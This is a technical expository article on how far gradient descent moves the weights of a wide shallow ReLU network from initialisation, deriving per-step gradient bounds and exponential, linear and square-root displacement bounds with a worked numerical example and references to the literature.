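# Bounding how far gradient descent moves the weights of a shallow ReLU network

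## The network, the training rule and the distance in question

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, is to compute which change in the weights reduces the error fastest, take a small step in that direction, and repeat.

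Gradient descent works well in practice, but it is surprisingly hard to prove that it should. The error is a non-convex function of the weights, so it can have local minima where gradient descent gets stuck. In networks of ReLU units, a very common kind, the slope of the error also jumps at some weights. The standard theorems about gradient descent assume that the error is convex or at least smooth, and here it is neither.

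One way around the problem is to prove that the weights stay close to their random starting values throughout training. The analysis then only needs to cover the loss near those values, where a wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. A chain of inequalities gives an upper bound on how far the weights can be from their starting values after T steps, and a further inequality limits how much the error can have changed over that distance. Researchers developed this method for small networks in 2018 and still use it. For instance, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* that the weights of a sufficiently wide deep network stay near their starting values at every step of training.

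### The network

The technique is easiest to follow in a shallow network, which has a single layer of hidden units between input and output. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied this one:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r ReLU(w_r·x), with the sum running over r = 1, …, m.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m hidden units, or neurons, has its own weight vector w_r, also d numbers long, and computes the inner product w_r·x (multiply matching entries, then add). ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. The sign a_r is +1 or −1 and determines whether the neuron's value is added to or subtracted from the output. The width of the network is m. The weight vectors are the rows of a matrix W with m rows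 and d columns.

The division by √m keeps the output at a sensible size. At the start the neurons push up and down at random, and a sum of m random pushes is typically about √m in size, so after the division the output is of order 1 however wide the network is. (Dividing by m instead changes the behaviour a good deal.)

Du and colleagues trained only W and kept the signs a_r fixed. This preserves the hard part of the problem, because the loss is still non-convex and non-smooth in W. Training the output weights with W frozen would instead be a convex, smooth problem. Training W alone is also enough to fit the data perfectly.

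Each entry of W starts as a random draw from the standard normal distribution, so each neuron's initial weight vector has length about √d and the whole initial matrix has Frobenius norm about √(md).

With fully independent draws, the untrained network's output is random. For an input of length 1 it has mean zero and variance 1/2, which complicates every formula. Symmetric initialisation removes this output by drawing only half of the neurons at random and giving each one a twin with the same weight vector and the opposite sign. The twins cancel exactly, so f(x) = 0 for every x before training. Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*, credit the idea to a 2020 paper by Daniely and used it to lower the width that convergence proofs require. Symmetric initialisation is mostly a convenience. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026)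 also adopt it in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, but note that it can be avoided by including an extra error term.

### The loss and the update

The training data are n inputs x_i with labels y_i. The loss measures how badly the network fits them:

L(W) = (1/2n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)².

The loss L is half the average squared gap between output and label. Suppose that every label is +1 or −1. At a symmetric start every output is 0, so every gap has size 1 and the loss is exactly L₀ = 0.5 for any such labels and any random draw. Independent starting weights would give 0.75 on average, because the random output adds 0.25. The residual size s = √(2L), which is the root mean square gap, is often easier to work with because it is in the same units as the labels. At the symmetric start, s₀ = 1.

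Gradient descent updates each neuron by the rule

w_r(t+1) = w_r(t) − η ∂L/∂w_r, where ∂L/∂w_r = (1/(n√m)) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) a_r x_i,

and the sum takes in only those inputs for which the neuron is switched on. The factor η is the learning rate. In words, a neuron moves along a weighted mix of the inputs that switch it on, and the weights in the mix are the network's current errors on those inputs. An input that leaves the neuron off has no effect on it in that step. Strictly speaking ReLU has no slope at zero, and the formula settles the matter by counting a neuron at exactly zero as on, which is also what people do in practice.

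Because the sign a_r appears in the gradient, the first step pushes the twins in each pair in opposite directions. Their outputs then stop cancelling, and the network's output begins to move away from zero.

Du and colleagues sum the squared errors, whereas the formula above averages them. Their gradient is therefore n times larger, so a learning rate of 0.001 here corresponds to 0.000001 in their convention when n = 1,000.

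A single example will supply the numbers from here on. All its inputs have length 1 and its labels are ±1.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | d | 100 |
| Width (hidden units) | m | 10,000 |
| Trained weights | md | 1,000,000 |
| Training examples | n | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | η | 0.001 |
| Steps | T | 100 |
| Total learning time | ηT | 0.1 |
| Starting loss | L₀ | 0.5 |
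| Starting residual size | s₀ | 1 |
| Starting length of one neuron's weights | √d | about 10 |
| Starting length of the whole matrix | √(md) | about 1,000 |

The network has a thousand weights for every example, which is well into the overparameterised regime. The product ηT has its own row in the table because most of the bounds depend on the learning rate η and the number of steps T only through this product.

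### Measuring the distance

The displacement D is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the current matrix and the starting one, ‖W(T) − W(0)‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of that difference. This is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two matrices, treated as points in a space with a million dimensions.

The per-neuron displacement ‖w_r(T) − w_r(0)‖ is the Euclidean distance that one neuron's weight vector has moved, and many proofs use the largest such value over all neurons. The squares of the per-neuron displacements add up to D², so the largest is at most D, and D is at most √m times the largest, a factor of 100 in the example. If D = 1, every neuron could have moved by 0.01, or one neuron could have moved by 1 while the other 9,999 did not move.

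The Frobenius distance is the natural choice for questions about the loss because gradient descent takes its steps in this geometry and the distance limits what the network can compute. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves bounds on both the output and the gradient of a randomly initialised ReLU network in terms of its distance from initialisation. The bounds do not depend on the number of hidden units, which matters because a million small weights could in principle add up to a large effect.

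Per-neuron displacement is used to track the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on for which inputs. When x has length 1, moving w_r by some distance changes w_r·x by at most that distance, so a neuron that started at w_r·x = 0.5 and has moved by 0.01 must still be on. Only neurons that started very near the threshold can have switched. Since w_r·x is initially a standard normal random variable, the chance that it lies within R of zero is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. Du and colleagues use this bound in their proof. If no neuron in the example has moved by more than R = 0.01, then on average at most 80 of the 10,000 can have switched for a given input.

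This also shows that a neuron's movement has to be small compared with 1, not just compared with 10, the length of its weight vector, for the activation pattern to hold. That length is spread over 100 directions, so the vector's inner product with any particular input is typically about 1.

The same caution applies to the whole matrix. Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, trained networks on synthetic data and found that the Frobenius distance stayed below a tenth of the starting norm. This is good evidence that the weights stay near their starting values, but weaker evidence that little has happened, because the starting norm can be large just from the number of entries. In the running example, a tenth of the starting norm would be 100, and a far smaller displacement can already change the output completely.

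Theorists who study generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set, often want another measure of distance. In *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, Lei and Xie (2026) multiply each neuron's displacement by the size of its output weight and add up the results. They call this sum the path-norm of the distance from initialisation. Every output weight in the example has size 1/√m = 0.01, so the path-norm equals D if all neurons have moved equally far and D/100 if only one has moved. Lei and Xie trained shallow networks with up to 262,144 hidden units to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and found that the path-norm measured from initialisation was much smaller than the one measured from zero. Their guarantees on test error were below 1, whereas a guarantee of 1 or more is uninformative. For the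 training loss, D and the per-neuron displacements are enough.

### Two questions, and where the technique came from

A rough calculation for one input makes it plausible that a wide network can fit its data while its weights barely move. About 5,000 of the 10,000 neurons are on for a given x. Suppose each of them moves by 0.02 along x, towards it or away from it depending on the neuron's sign. Each then adds 0.02/100 to the output, and together they raise it from 0 to 1. The total displacement is 0.02 × √5,000, about 1.4, against a starting norm of 1,000. Fitting a thousand inputs at once takes more movement, by an amount that depends on how similar the inputs are. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this lazy training, meaning that the network stays close to its linear approximation around its starting weights throughout training.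 They doubt that it explains the success of neural networks in practice, since the image-recognition networks they tested did worse when trained lazily.

The same inequalities also limit how much the loss can have changed after a given amount of training. If the weights cannot have moved far, and the loss cannot change much over a short distance, then the loss must still be close to its initial value. This gives a lower bound on the loss, and so a minimum training time. Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, and Na and Yang (2025), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, used the slow growth of the weights to prove that some functions of many variables take extremely long to learn, at any width.

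Li and Liang wanted to explain why gradient descent succeeds on ReLU networks, for a classification task in which the data fall into well-separated clusters. They observed that the wider the network, the less likely any given neuron is to switch on or off for any given input within a fixed number of steps. In the simplest version of their proof, the gradient for each neuron never exceeds some constant C, up to logarithmic factors, so after t steps with learning rate η no neuron has moved further than Cηt. A neuron whose starting inner products with the data are all at least τ in absolute value therefore cannot switch while ηt is below τ/(2C). During this period they could replace the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient", computed as if every neuron kept its starting activation pattern, because the two agree exactly for most neurons. The pseudo gradient is large whenever the error is large,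 so training makes progress, and with enough width the error becomes small before the period ends.

The width that argument requires grows as the target error shrinks, so it does not show that the loss of a fixed-size network goes to zero. Du and colleagues removed this dependence a couple of months later for the squared loss, proving that a wide enough network reaches zero training loss provided no two inputs are parallel. Their proof also needs the weights to stay near their starting values, but throughout training, because the convergence rate depends on most activation patterns staying unchanged. In their experiments, with 1,000 random inputs of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, random labels and 100 passes of gradient descent, wider networks had a smaller maximum per-neuron displacement and a smaller share of changed activation patterns.

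## Bounding the length of one training step

One step of gradient descent moves the weight matrix by the learning rate times the gradient, so the step has length η‖∇L(W)‖_F. We choose η, so only the gradient needs a bound. For the shallow network with unit-length inputs, the gradient's norm is at most s, the current residual size.

### From one neuron to the whole matrix

Write e_i = f(x_i) − y_i for the network's error on example i. The gradient for neuron r is 1/(n√m) times the sum of the vectors e_i a_r x_i, taken over the inputs that switch the neuron on. Its length satisfies

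‖∂L/∂w_r‖ ≤ (1/(n√m)) Σ |e_i| ≤ s/√m.

The left-hand inequality follows from the triangle inequality. Each vector e_i a_r x_i has length |e_i|, because a_r is ±1 and x_i has length 1. The sum of the |e_i| also includes terms for inputs that leave the neuron off, which can only make it larger. The right-hand inequality holds because (1/n) Σ |e_i| is the average size of the errors, which never exceeds their root mean square, s.

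The squared Frobenius norm of the full gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of its m rows. Each of these is at most s²/m, so the total is at most s², and

‖∇L(W)‖_F ≤ s.

The width cancels. Du and colleagues use the same per-neuron inequality in their convergence proof, except for a factor of n that comes from summing the loss.

At the start of the running example, s = 1 and each neuron's gradient has length at most 0.01. The first step therefore moves each neuron by at most 0.00001 and the whole matrix by at most 0.001. Before that step, each neuron has length about 10 and the matrix has length about 1,000.

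The bound is usually loose. About half the neurons are off for any given input, which alone lowers the limit to about 0.71s. The triangle inequality loosens the bound much more, because it is tight only if all the vectors e_i x_i point the same way. If the inputs are random directions and the labels are chosen by coin flips, these vectors mostly cancel. The expected squared norm of the gradient at the symmetric start is then 1/(2n), so for n = 1000 the norm is about 0.022, about 45 times below the bound. But the bound has to hold for every dataset, including a thousand copies of a single example, for which the norm is about 0.71.

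### How far the output can move when the weights move

A gradient describes tiny changes. For changes of any size, take two weight matrices W and V, with rows w_r and v_r, and a unit-length input x. Then

|f_W(x) − f_V(x)| ≤ (1/√m) Σ |ReLU(w_r·x) − ReLU(v_r·x)|

≤ (1/√m) Σ |(w_r − v_r)·x|

≤ (1/√m) Σ ‖w_r − v_r‖

≤ ‖W − V‖_F.

The first line uses the triangle inequality again. The second holds because ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the gap between two numbers. If both numbers are positive, the gap stays the same; if both are negative, it becomes zero; and if only one is positive, it shrinks to that number. The third line holds because the inner product of a vector with a unit vector is at most the vector's length. The last line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of m numbers is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares. This √m cancels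 the 1/√m in front.

So the output on any unit-length input is a 1-Lipschitz function of the weights. Raising one output from 0 to 1 therefore requires a displacement of at least 1, compared with about 1.4 in the previous section's rough calculation. The difference comes from the neurons that are off.

The residual size inherits the property. Collect the n outputs into one vector and the n labels into another. Then s is the distance between the two vectors divided by √n. Replacing W by V moves each of the n outputs by at most ‖W − V‖_F, so it moves the output vector by at most √n‖W − V‖_F, and the distance to the labels cannot change by more than that. Dividing by √n gives

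|s(W) − s(V)| ≤ ‖W − V‖_F.

After one step of the running example, s is therefore still at least 0.999.

This agrees with the gradient bound. Since L = s²/2, the gradient of L is s times the gradient of s. The gradient of s has length at most 1 because s is 1-Lipschitz, so the gradient of L has length at most s. The loss has no global Lipschitz constant, because s can be arbitrarily large for weights far from the start. It is therefore more convenient to follow s.

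### Sensitivity to the input is a different quantity

In papers, "the Lipschitz constant of a neural network" usually refers to a different constant, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. This constant matters for adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to change the network's answer.

The two constants can differ greatly. At a symmetric start the network outputs 0 for every input, so its Lipschitz constant in the input is exactly 0, but the gradient of its output with respect to the weights has norm about 0.71 at any unit-length input. With independent starting weights, the constant in the input is of order √d, or about 10 in the example, whatever the width. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, cite this result from their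 earlier work and extend it to deep networks without bias terms. If the network is wide enough, the constant grows with the number of hidden layers only like the square root of a logarithm. By that formula, the constant for a hundred hidden layers is about 2.4 times as large as for one.

Those results describe untrained networks. Evangelidis and Krahmer also cover training in *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (ICML 2026). They prove that for smooth activation functions, the local Lipschitz constant in the input does not increase with width, either at random initialization or throughout lazy training, and their numerical experiments are consistent with this. However, their upper bound grows exponentially with depth, as Dirksen and colleagues point out. The theorem does not apply to the network studied here because ReLU is not smooth, and Dirksen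 and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work.

None of this enters the bound on a training step, since the training inputs never change.

### Why the kink at zero does no harm here

Both estimates hold even though ReLU is not differentiable at zero. The gradient bound requires only that each neuron's on-off factor is at most 1, which is true whether a neuron at exactly zero counts as on or off. The Lipschitz estimate compares the values of ReLU at two points and uses no derivative.

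The kink makes the loss non-smooth, meaning that its gradient is not a Lipschitz function of the weights. When neuron r crosses zero on input i, the gradient jumps by |e_i|/(n√m), which is 0.00001 at the start of the running example. This jump happens over an arbitrarily small movement of the weights, so no finite constant bounds the ratio of the gradient's change to the weights' change.

Without smoothness, there is no standard guarantee that a small enough step along the negative gradient lowers the loss. The estimates in this section bound how fast things can change but cannot show that training makes progress. In practice, according to *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), non-smoothness almost never causes trouble for ReLU networks trained from random weights.

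Proofs handle the kink by limiting how many neurons switch sign and how much error each switch can cause. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* bounds the error as follows. If a neuron has changed sign on some input since the start, its value on that input has passed through zero, so the value's magnitude is now at most the distance the neuron has moved. A neuron that has barely moved can therefore cause only a small error by switching.

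A smooth activation gives sharper results. In *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use almost the same set-up as the running example, with the averaged loss, unit-length inputs, fixed output weights and a symmetric start. But their network is deep, and its activation must have bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. They study the inner products between the output's gradients on different inputs, which largely determine how training proceeds. Here the gap between these inner products and their infinite-width values shrinks like m^(−1/2), while the earlier rate for deep ReLU networks was of the type m^(−1/6). At m = 10,000, ignoring constants, these rates give 0.01 and 0.22.

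### Which norm, and how long the inputs are

The Lipschitz estimate also holds with the operator norm in place of the Frobenius norm. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it never exceeds the Frobenius norm. The vector of signs a has Euclidean norm √m, and the vector of ReLU values changes by at most ‖(W − V)x‖, so the output changes by at most the operator norm of W − V.

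The operator norm can be much smaller than the Frobenius norm. If the difference between two matrices of the example's shape is pure random noise with Frobenius norm 1, its operator norm is only about 0.11. But a training step is not random noise. The gradient of the output on one input x has rank one, because every row is a multiple of x, so its two norms are equal. *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar rank-one form to bound the gradient by a constant times the norm of the residual, for a deeper network in which only one inner layer is trained.

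Another advantage of Frobenius distance is that we can measure the movement and the gradient in the same norm. The change in the loss over a small movement is the inner product of the gradient and the movement, which Cauchy–Schwarz bounds by the product of their Frobenius norms. If we measure the movement in the operator norm, we must measure the gradient by the sum of its singular values, which can be up to ten times its Frobenius norm when d = 100.

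Inputs of other lengths change the constants. Let R be the root mean square length of the training inputs. The gradient has norm at most Rs, and s is R-Lipschitz in the weights. For a single output, the Lipschitz constant is the length of its own input. An image with 100 pixel values of around 1 has length about 10. With R = 10, a step can be ten times longer than with R = 1, and each unit of distance can change s by ten times as much, so the largest possible change in s from the first step goes from 0.001 to 0.1. In these bounds, multiplying the inputs by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 100.

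The same formula applies when neurons have bias terms. Giving each neuron a trainable bias is equivalent to adding a constant entry of 1 to every input, so an input of length 1 then has length √2.

Du and colleagues assume inputs of unit length only to simplify their proof. If the input lengths lie between two positive constants, the required network width depends on the ratio of the larger constant to the smaller.

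### Training both layers

So far the output signs a_r have stayed fixed. If gradient descent changes them too, each layer's gradient depends on the size of the other layer:

‖∇_W L‖_F ≤ s‖a‖/√m, and ‖∇_a L‖ ≤ s‖W‖_op/√m.

The reasoning is the same as before, except that it now uses the output's gradient with respect to a, which is the vector of neuron values divided by √m. For a unit-length input, the vector of neuron values has length at most the operator norm of W.

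At the start of the running example, ‖a‖/√m is exactly 1 and ‖W‖_op/√m is about 1.14. Using the Frobenius norm of W instead of the operator norm would raise the second value to 10.

No single constant bounds the gradient for all weights any more, because doubling both layers quadruples the output and doubles its gradient. We can still bound the gradient inside a ball around the starting weights. If the two layers together have moved by at most 1, then ‖a‖/√m is at most 1.01, ‖W‖_op/√m is at most about 1.15, and the combined gradient has norm at most about 1.53s.

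One then has to show that training stays in the ball. The gradient bound can be used for this, even though it is only guaranteed inside the ball, because the first step to cross the boundary must start inside. If the steps that the bound allows are too short in total to reach the boundary, training never crosses it.

Du and colleagues argue this way for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. They show in one lemma that the hidden neurons move little as long as the output weights have moved little, and in another they show the converse. They then consider the earliest time at which either bound could fail and derive a contradiction.

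Because they track every weight separately, they also need a bound on the largest starting value of any neuron on any training input. With probability at least 1 − δ, this value is at most 3√log(mn/δ), which is about 14 in the example for δ = 0.01. The bound is loose, since ten million independent standard normal draws rarely produce a value much above 5. It adds a logarithmic factor to the width they require, but the theorem otherwise has the same form as for the first layer alone.

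*Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) bounds the movement of both layers of a wide two-layer network over a fixed training time, for any non-polynomial Lipschitz activation. The proof assumes that the derivative of the loss stays below a constant independent of the width. For the squared loss, that derivative is the error itself, so the assumption bounds the errors.

### Deeper networks

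With more layers, the same dependence compounds. Suppose we replace the weight matrices of a deep ReLU network one layer at a time. Each replacement changes the output by at most the operator norm of that layer's change times the product of the other layers' operator norms. This product takes the place of the single constant 1. If every layer of a ten-layer network has operator norm 2, the product is 2⁹ = 512. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) similarly bounds the output itself by a constant times the product of all the layers' operator norms.

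Products like these can be very pessimistic, partly because the distance between weights is a poor measure of the distance between functions. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 1,000 and dividing the next by 1,000 moves the weights a long way but leaves the function unchanged. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proves that a bound of the product type can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor for this reason. Its alternative compares networks through the products of weights along each path from input to output, which such rescaling does not change.

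Near a random start, the product of the layers' operator norms can be bounded using the distance the weights have moved. Vaishnavh Nagarajan does this in the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* for random starting weights of typical size 1/√H, where H is the width. A layer's operator norm is at most its starting value plus the Frobenius distance r that the weights have moved. The starting value does not grow with H, apart from logarithmic factors, so each layer contributes at most a constant times (1 + r), up to those factors. Over D layers, the output is at most of order c^D (1 + r)^D (‖x‖ + 1), where c is constant up to logarithmic factors. The gradient with respect to the weights obeys the same bound with an extra factor of D.

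Using different norms for the initial weights and for their movement is important here. Nagarajan shows that the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms at initialization grows at least like H^(D−2), so a bound that used only Frobenius norms would depend heavily on width.

The exponential dependence on depth can also be avoided if the weights stay close enough to their initial values. *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that the outputs of the hidden layers then change by at most a constant times √L times the sum of the operator norms of the changes in the layers' weight matrices, where L is the depth.

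Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, measure distance differently. They divide each layer's change by that layer's own size, both in the Frobenius norm, and combine the layers as a product:

(1 + ‖ΔW_1‖/‖W_1‖) × … × (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1.

In a network that only multiplies its input by two numbers a and b, changing each number by 10% changes the output by at most 1.1 × 1.1 − 1, or 21%. With 16 layers, the same 10% gives 1.1^16 − 1, or about 360%. Their theorem bounds the relative change in a network's output by this expression, with each layer's relative change in place of the 10%, times a constant that is exponential in depth. The constant depends on how evenly the weight matrices stretch different vectors and on how much of its input the activation passes on. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU because ReLU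 can turn a nonzero input into zero. They model ReLU as passing on half of its input, and they assume, without a proof, that the gradient obeys the same product formula.

Their experiment broadly supports this. They trained networks of 2 and 16 layers on handwritten digits, froze each at ten points during training, and moved the weights along the gradient by varying relative amounts. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the change in the gradient grew roughly exponentially with the size of the movement. In the 2-layer network, they grew much more slowly. They conclude that neural networks do not have Lipschitz gradients in practice, and they built an optimiser, Fromage, that controls the relative size of each layer's update and needs little tuning of the learning rate.

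For the wide shallow network, though, relative distance is misleading because the starting norm is large. A displacement of 1 can move the output from 0 to about 0.7, but the predicted change is only about 0.1% with the constants that Bernstein and colleagues use for ReLU. The output can move this much because it is a sum of 10,000 terms that almost cancel, and small coordinated changes in those terms add up.

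## Adding up the steps

After T steps, the weights differ from their starting values by the sum of all the updates:

W(T) − W(0) = −η [∇L(W(0)) + ∇L(W(1)) + … + ∇L(W(T−1))].

This is a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate matrices W(1), …, W(T−1) cancel. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, and the gradient at step t has norm at most s_t, the residual size at that step. Therefore

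D_T ≤ η Σ ‖∇L(W(t))‖_F ≤ η Σ s_t, with t running from 0 to T − 1.

A single neuron's gradient has length at most s_t/√m, so no neuron moves further than (η/√m) Σ s_t.

The same argument appears in many convergence proofs. *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks* applies it to a ReLU network with one-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1, where gradient descent trains only the thresholds at which the neurons switch on. No threshold moves further than (2η/√m) Σ s_t, where s_t is now the square root of the squared error integrated over the interval. The extra factor of 2 is a rounded-up bound on the L² norm of a step function on this interval, which is at most √2. *Stabilize Deep ResNet with A Sharp Scaling Factor τ* (2019) bounds the Frobenius norm of each gradient in a deep network by a constant times the square root of the current loss, then adds up the steps in the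 same way.

The triangle inequality is exact when all the steps point the same way and loose when they reverse direction. In the running example it is nearly exact, because with random inputs and labels the gradient (of norm 0.022) hardly changes over such a short run. The true displacement is therefore about 0.1 × 0.022 = 0.0022, and nearly all the slack in the bounds below comes from replacing 0.022 by s = 1.

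It remains to bound the sum of the residual sizes, and the answer depends on what we know about the loss during training.

### Three bounds for a finite run

Suppose first that we know nothing. The residual size is a 1-Lipschitz function of the weights, so s_t ≤ s₀ + D_t. Each step then adds at most η(s₀ + D_t) to the bound on the displacement:

D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + η(s₀ + D_t).

Adding s₀ to both sides gives D_{t+1} + s₀ ≤ (1 + η)(D_t + s₀). The quantity D_t + s₀ starts at s₀ and grows by a factor of at most 1 + η per step, so

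D_T ≤ s₀((1 + η)^T − 1).

This exponential bound holds for any unit-length inputs, any labels, any learning rate and any starting weights, and the kinks in ReLU don't affect it. In the example, the bound is 1.001¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 0.105.

The exponential covers cases where the learning rate is too large and gradient descent increases the loss. Suppose the dataset is a thousand copies of one example. As long as the same half of the neurons stay on, each step multiplies the error by 1 − η/2. With η = 10 that factor is −4, so the network overshoots the label by more each time and the error grows exponentially.

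If the loss never rises, then s_t ≤ s₀ at every step and the sum is at most T s₀:

D_T ≤ ηT s₀.

The linear bound requires only that the loss never exceeds its starting value. It gives 0.1 in the example, so the extra assumption improves the answer by only 5%. Dividing either bound by √m = 100 gives a bound for each individual neuron, so no neuron moves further than about 0.001. On average, then, at most about 8 of the 10,000 neurons can have switched on or off for a given input.

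The square-root bound needs a stronger assumption, namely that every step makes a guaranteed amount of progress:

L_{t+1} ≤ L_t − (η/2)‖∇L(W(t))‖².

Adding this up over all the steps shows that the squared gradient norms sum to at most 2(L₀ − L_T)/η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

D_T ≤ η√T · √(2(L₀ − L_T)/η) = √(2ηT(L₀ − L_T)).

The loss cannot fall below zero, so the right-hand side is at most √(2ηT L₀) = s₀√(ηT). In the example this is about 0.32, roughly three times the linear bound. The two bounds are equal at ηT = 1, and the square-root bound is tighter for larger ηT. The table uses η = 0.001 and assumes that the loss might fall to zero.

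| ηT | Steps | Exponential bound | Linear bound | Square-root bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.72 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | about 21,900 | 10 | 3.2 |

The square-root bound can be much tighter than these figures if we know how much the loss actually fell. With random inputs and labels, the loss in the running example falls by only about ηT × 0.022², or 0.00005. Using that instead of 0.5 bounds the displacement by 0.0032, against a true value of about 0.0022. When the gradient stays roughly constant, the bound computed from the actual fall is too large by a factor of only about √2.

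The guaranteed progress per step is a standard fact for smooth losses when η is at most one over the smoothness constant (the Lipschitz constant of the gradient). Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, give such a constant for shallow networks whose activation function is bounded and has bounded first and second derivatives, such as tanh. The constant hardly depends on the width m, because the output can be as large as a multiple of √m but its second derivatives shrink like 1/√m, and the two effects cancel. For a tanh version of the running example, the constant is about 1.8, and their condition η ≤ 1/(2 × 1.8) allows η up to about 0.28. The square-root bound then holds at any width.

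With ReLU, the loss has no smoothness constant, so we have to check the progress per step during a run or prove it another way.

### Expanding the squared distance

One of those other means avoids the step lengths and follows the squared displacement directly. Expanding the square after one update gives

D_{t+1}² = D_t² + 2η⟨∇L(W(t)), W(0) − W(t)⟩ + η²‖∇L(W(t))‖²,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product of two matrices. If the loss were convex, its graph would lie above its tangents, and the inner product would be at most L₀ − L_t. The squared gradient norm is at most s_t² = 2L_t. Together these give

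D_{t+1}² ≤ D_t² + 2ηL₀ − 2η(1 − η)L_t.

For η ≤ 1 we can drop the last term, so D² grows by at most 2ηL₀ per step and D_T ≤ √(2ηT L₀). This is the square-root bound again, but it now holds even if the loss is not smooth or goes up on some steps, as long as it is convex in the weights. The loss is exactly convex for the linearised network, which is the first-order approximation of the network around its starting weights, and approximately convex for a wide ReLU network whose weights have not moved far.

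Zhou and colleagues use this expansion in their paper on deep ReLU networks. They prove that, with high probability over the starting weights, the squared displacement after k steps is at most 4ηk, for every k up to T, and that the residual size never more than doubles. The displacement is therefore at most 2√(ηk), twice what a convex loss would give in the example. The lemma's only assumptions about the data are that the inputs have length 1 and the labels lie between −1 and 1.

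The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If the claim has held so far, the weights are close enough to their starting values that the gradient of the output has norm barely above 2. With a learning rate of at most 1/5, the step-length term is then no larger in size than the term −2ηL_t, so the two together cannot increase the distance. The starting loss adds at most η to the squared displacement and the failure of exact convexity adds at most 2η, for a total of at most 3η per step, which is within the 4η that the claim allows.

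Width is needed to keep the convexity error that small. For a network with L hidden layers (L here is the depth, not the loss) and a probability of failure of about δ, the condition is that m exceeds a constant times

L²² d³ (ηT)⁷ log³(m/δ).

They also assume ηT ≥ 1, which excludes the running example, where ηT = 0.1. Even with a single hidden layer, ηT = 1, δ = 0.01 and the unspecified constant set to 1, an input dimension of 100 requires a width of about 20 billion. Doubling the training time multiplies that width by at least 128, and adding a second hidden layer multiplies it by at least 4 million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it doesn't estimate when the weights of real networks start to move far from initialization. For short runs such as the example, the exponential bound gives a guarantee at any width.

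### When the target is easy to learn

The square-root bound has to cover every set of labels, including pure noise. If a network near the starting point already fits the data well, the weights tend to move less. The expansion shows why if we measure the distance to that reference network instead of to W(0). As long as the trained network has a higher loss than the reference, the convexity term pulls the weights towards it.

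Lei and colleagues take this route for smooth activations. Their reference network minimises the loss on new data plus a penalty for distance from the initial weights. If the total learning time is of order √n and the reference lies within a constant distance of the initial weights, the expected squared distance between the trained weights and the reference is bounded by a constant. This expectation is an average over random datasets, so the distance could be larger on a particular dataset.

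Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, bound the distance the weights move in terms of a number r that is larger for smoother target functions. They train both layers with a constant learning rate and a smooth activation. For r ≥ 1/2, the distance is at most 160 log T. For r < 1/2, it grows like T^(1/2 − r) up to logarithmic factors, which approaches the square-root rate as r goes to zero. The required width grows like T^(2r) for r ≥ 1/2 and T^(3−4r) for r < 1/2, times powers of d and log T.

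The logarithm helps only in very long runs. Even with a learning rate of 1, 160 log T is smaller than √T only after about 6 million steps. The theorem also ties the number of steps to the number of training examples, so a run of that length needs a very large dataset.

### One example at a time

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full gradient with the gradient on one randomly chosen example or a small batch. The telescoping sum still works, but the length of a step now depends on the error on the chosen examples, which can be much larger than the root mean square error s.

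The exponential bound still holds if we track the largest error on any single example instead of s. Each step has length at most η times this error, and no output can change by more than the weights move, so the largest error grows by a factor of at most 1 + η per step. With labels of ±1 and a symmetric start, the largest error is initially 1. The displacement after 100 steps is therefore again at most 0.105, whichever examples the algorithm draws.

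In practice, SGD moves the weights further than full-batch descent. At the start, the gradient on a single training example has norm about 0.71, compared with 0.022 for the average over all 1,000 examples. SGD steps point in nearly unrelated directions, so the displacement grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. After 100 steps it is about 0.0074, a little over three times the full-batch displacement.

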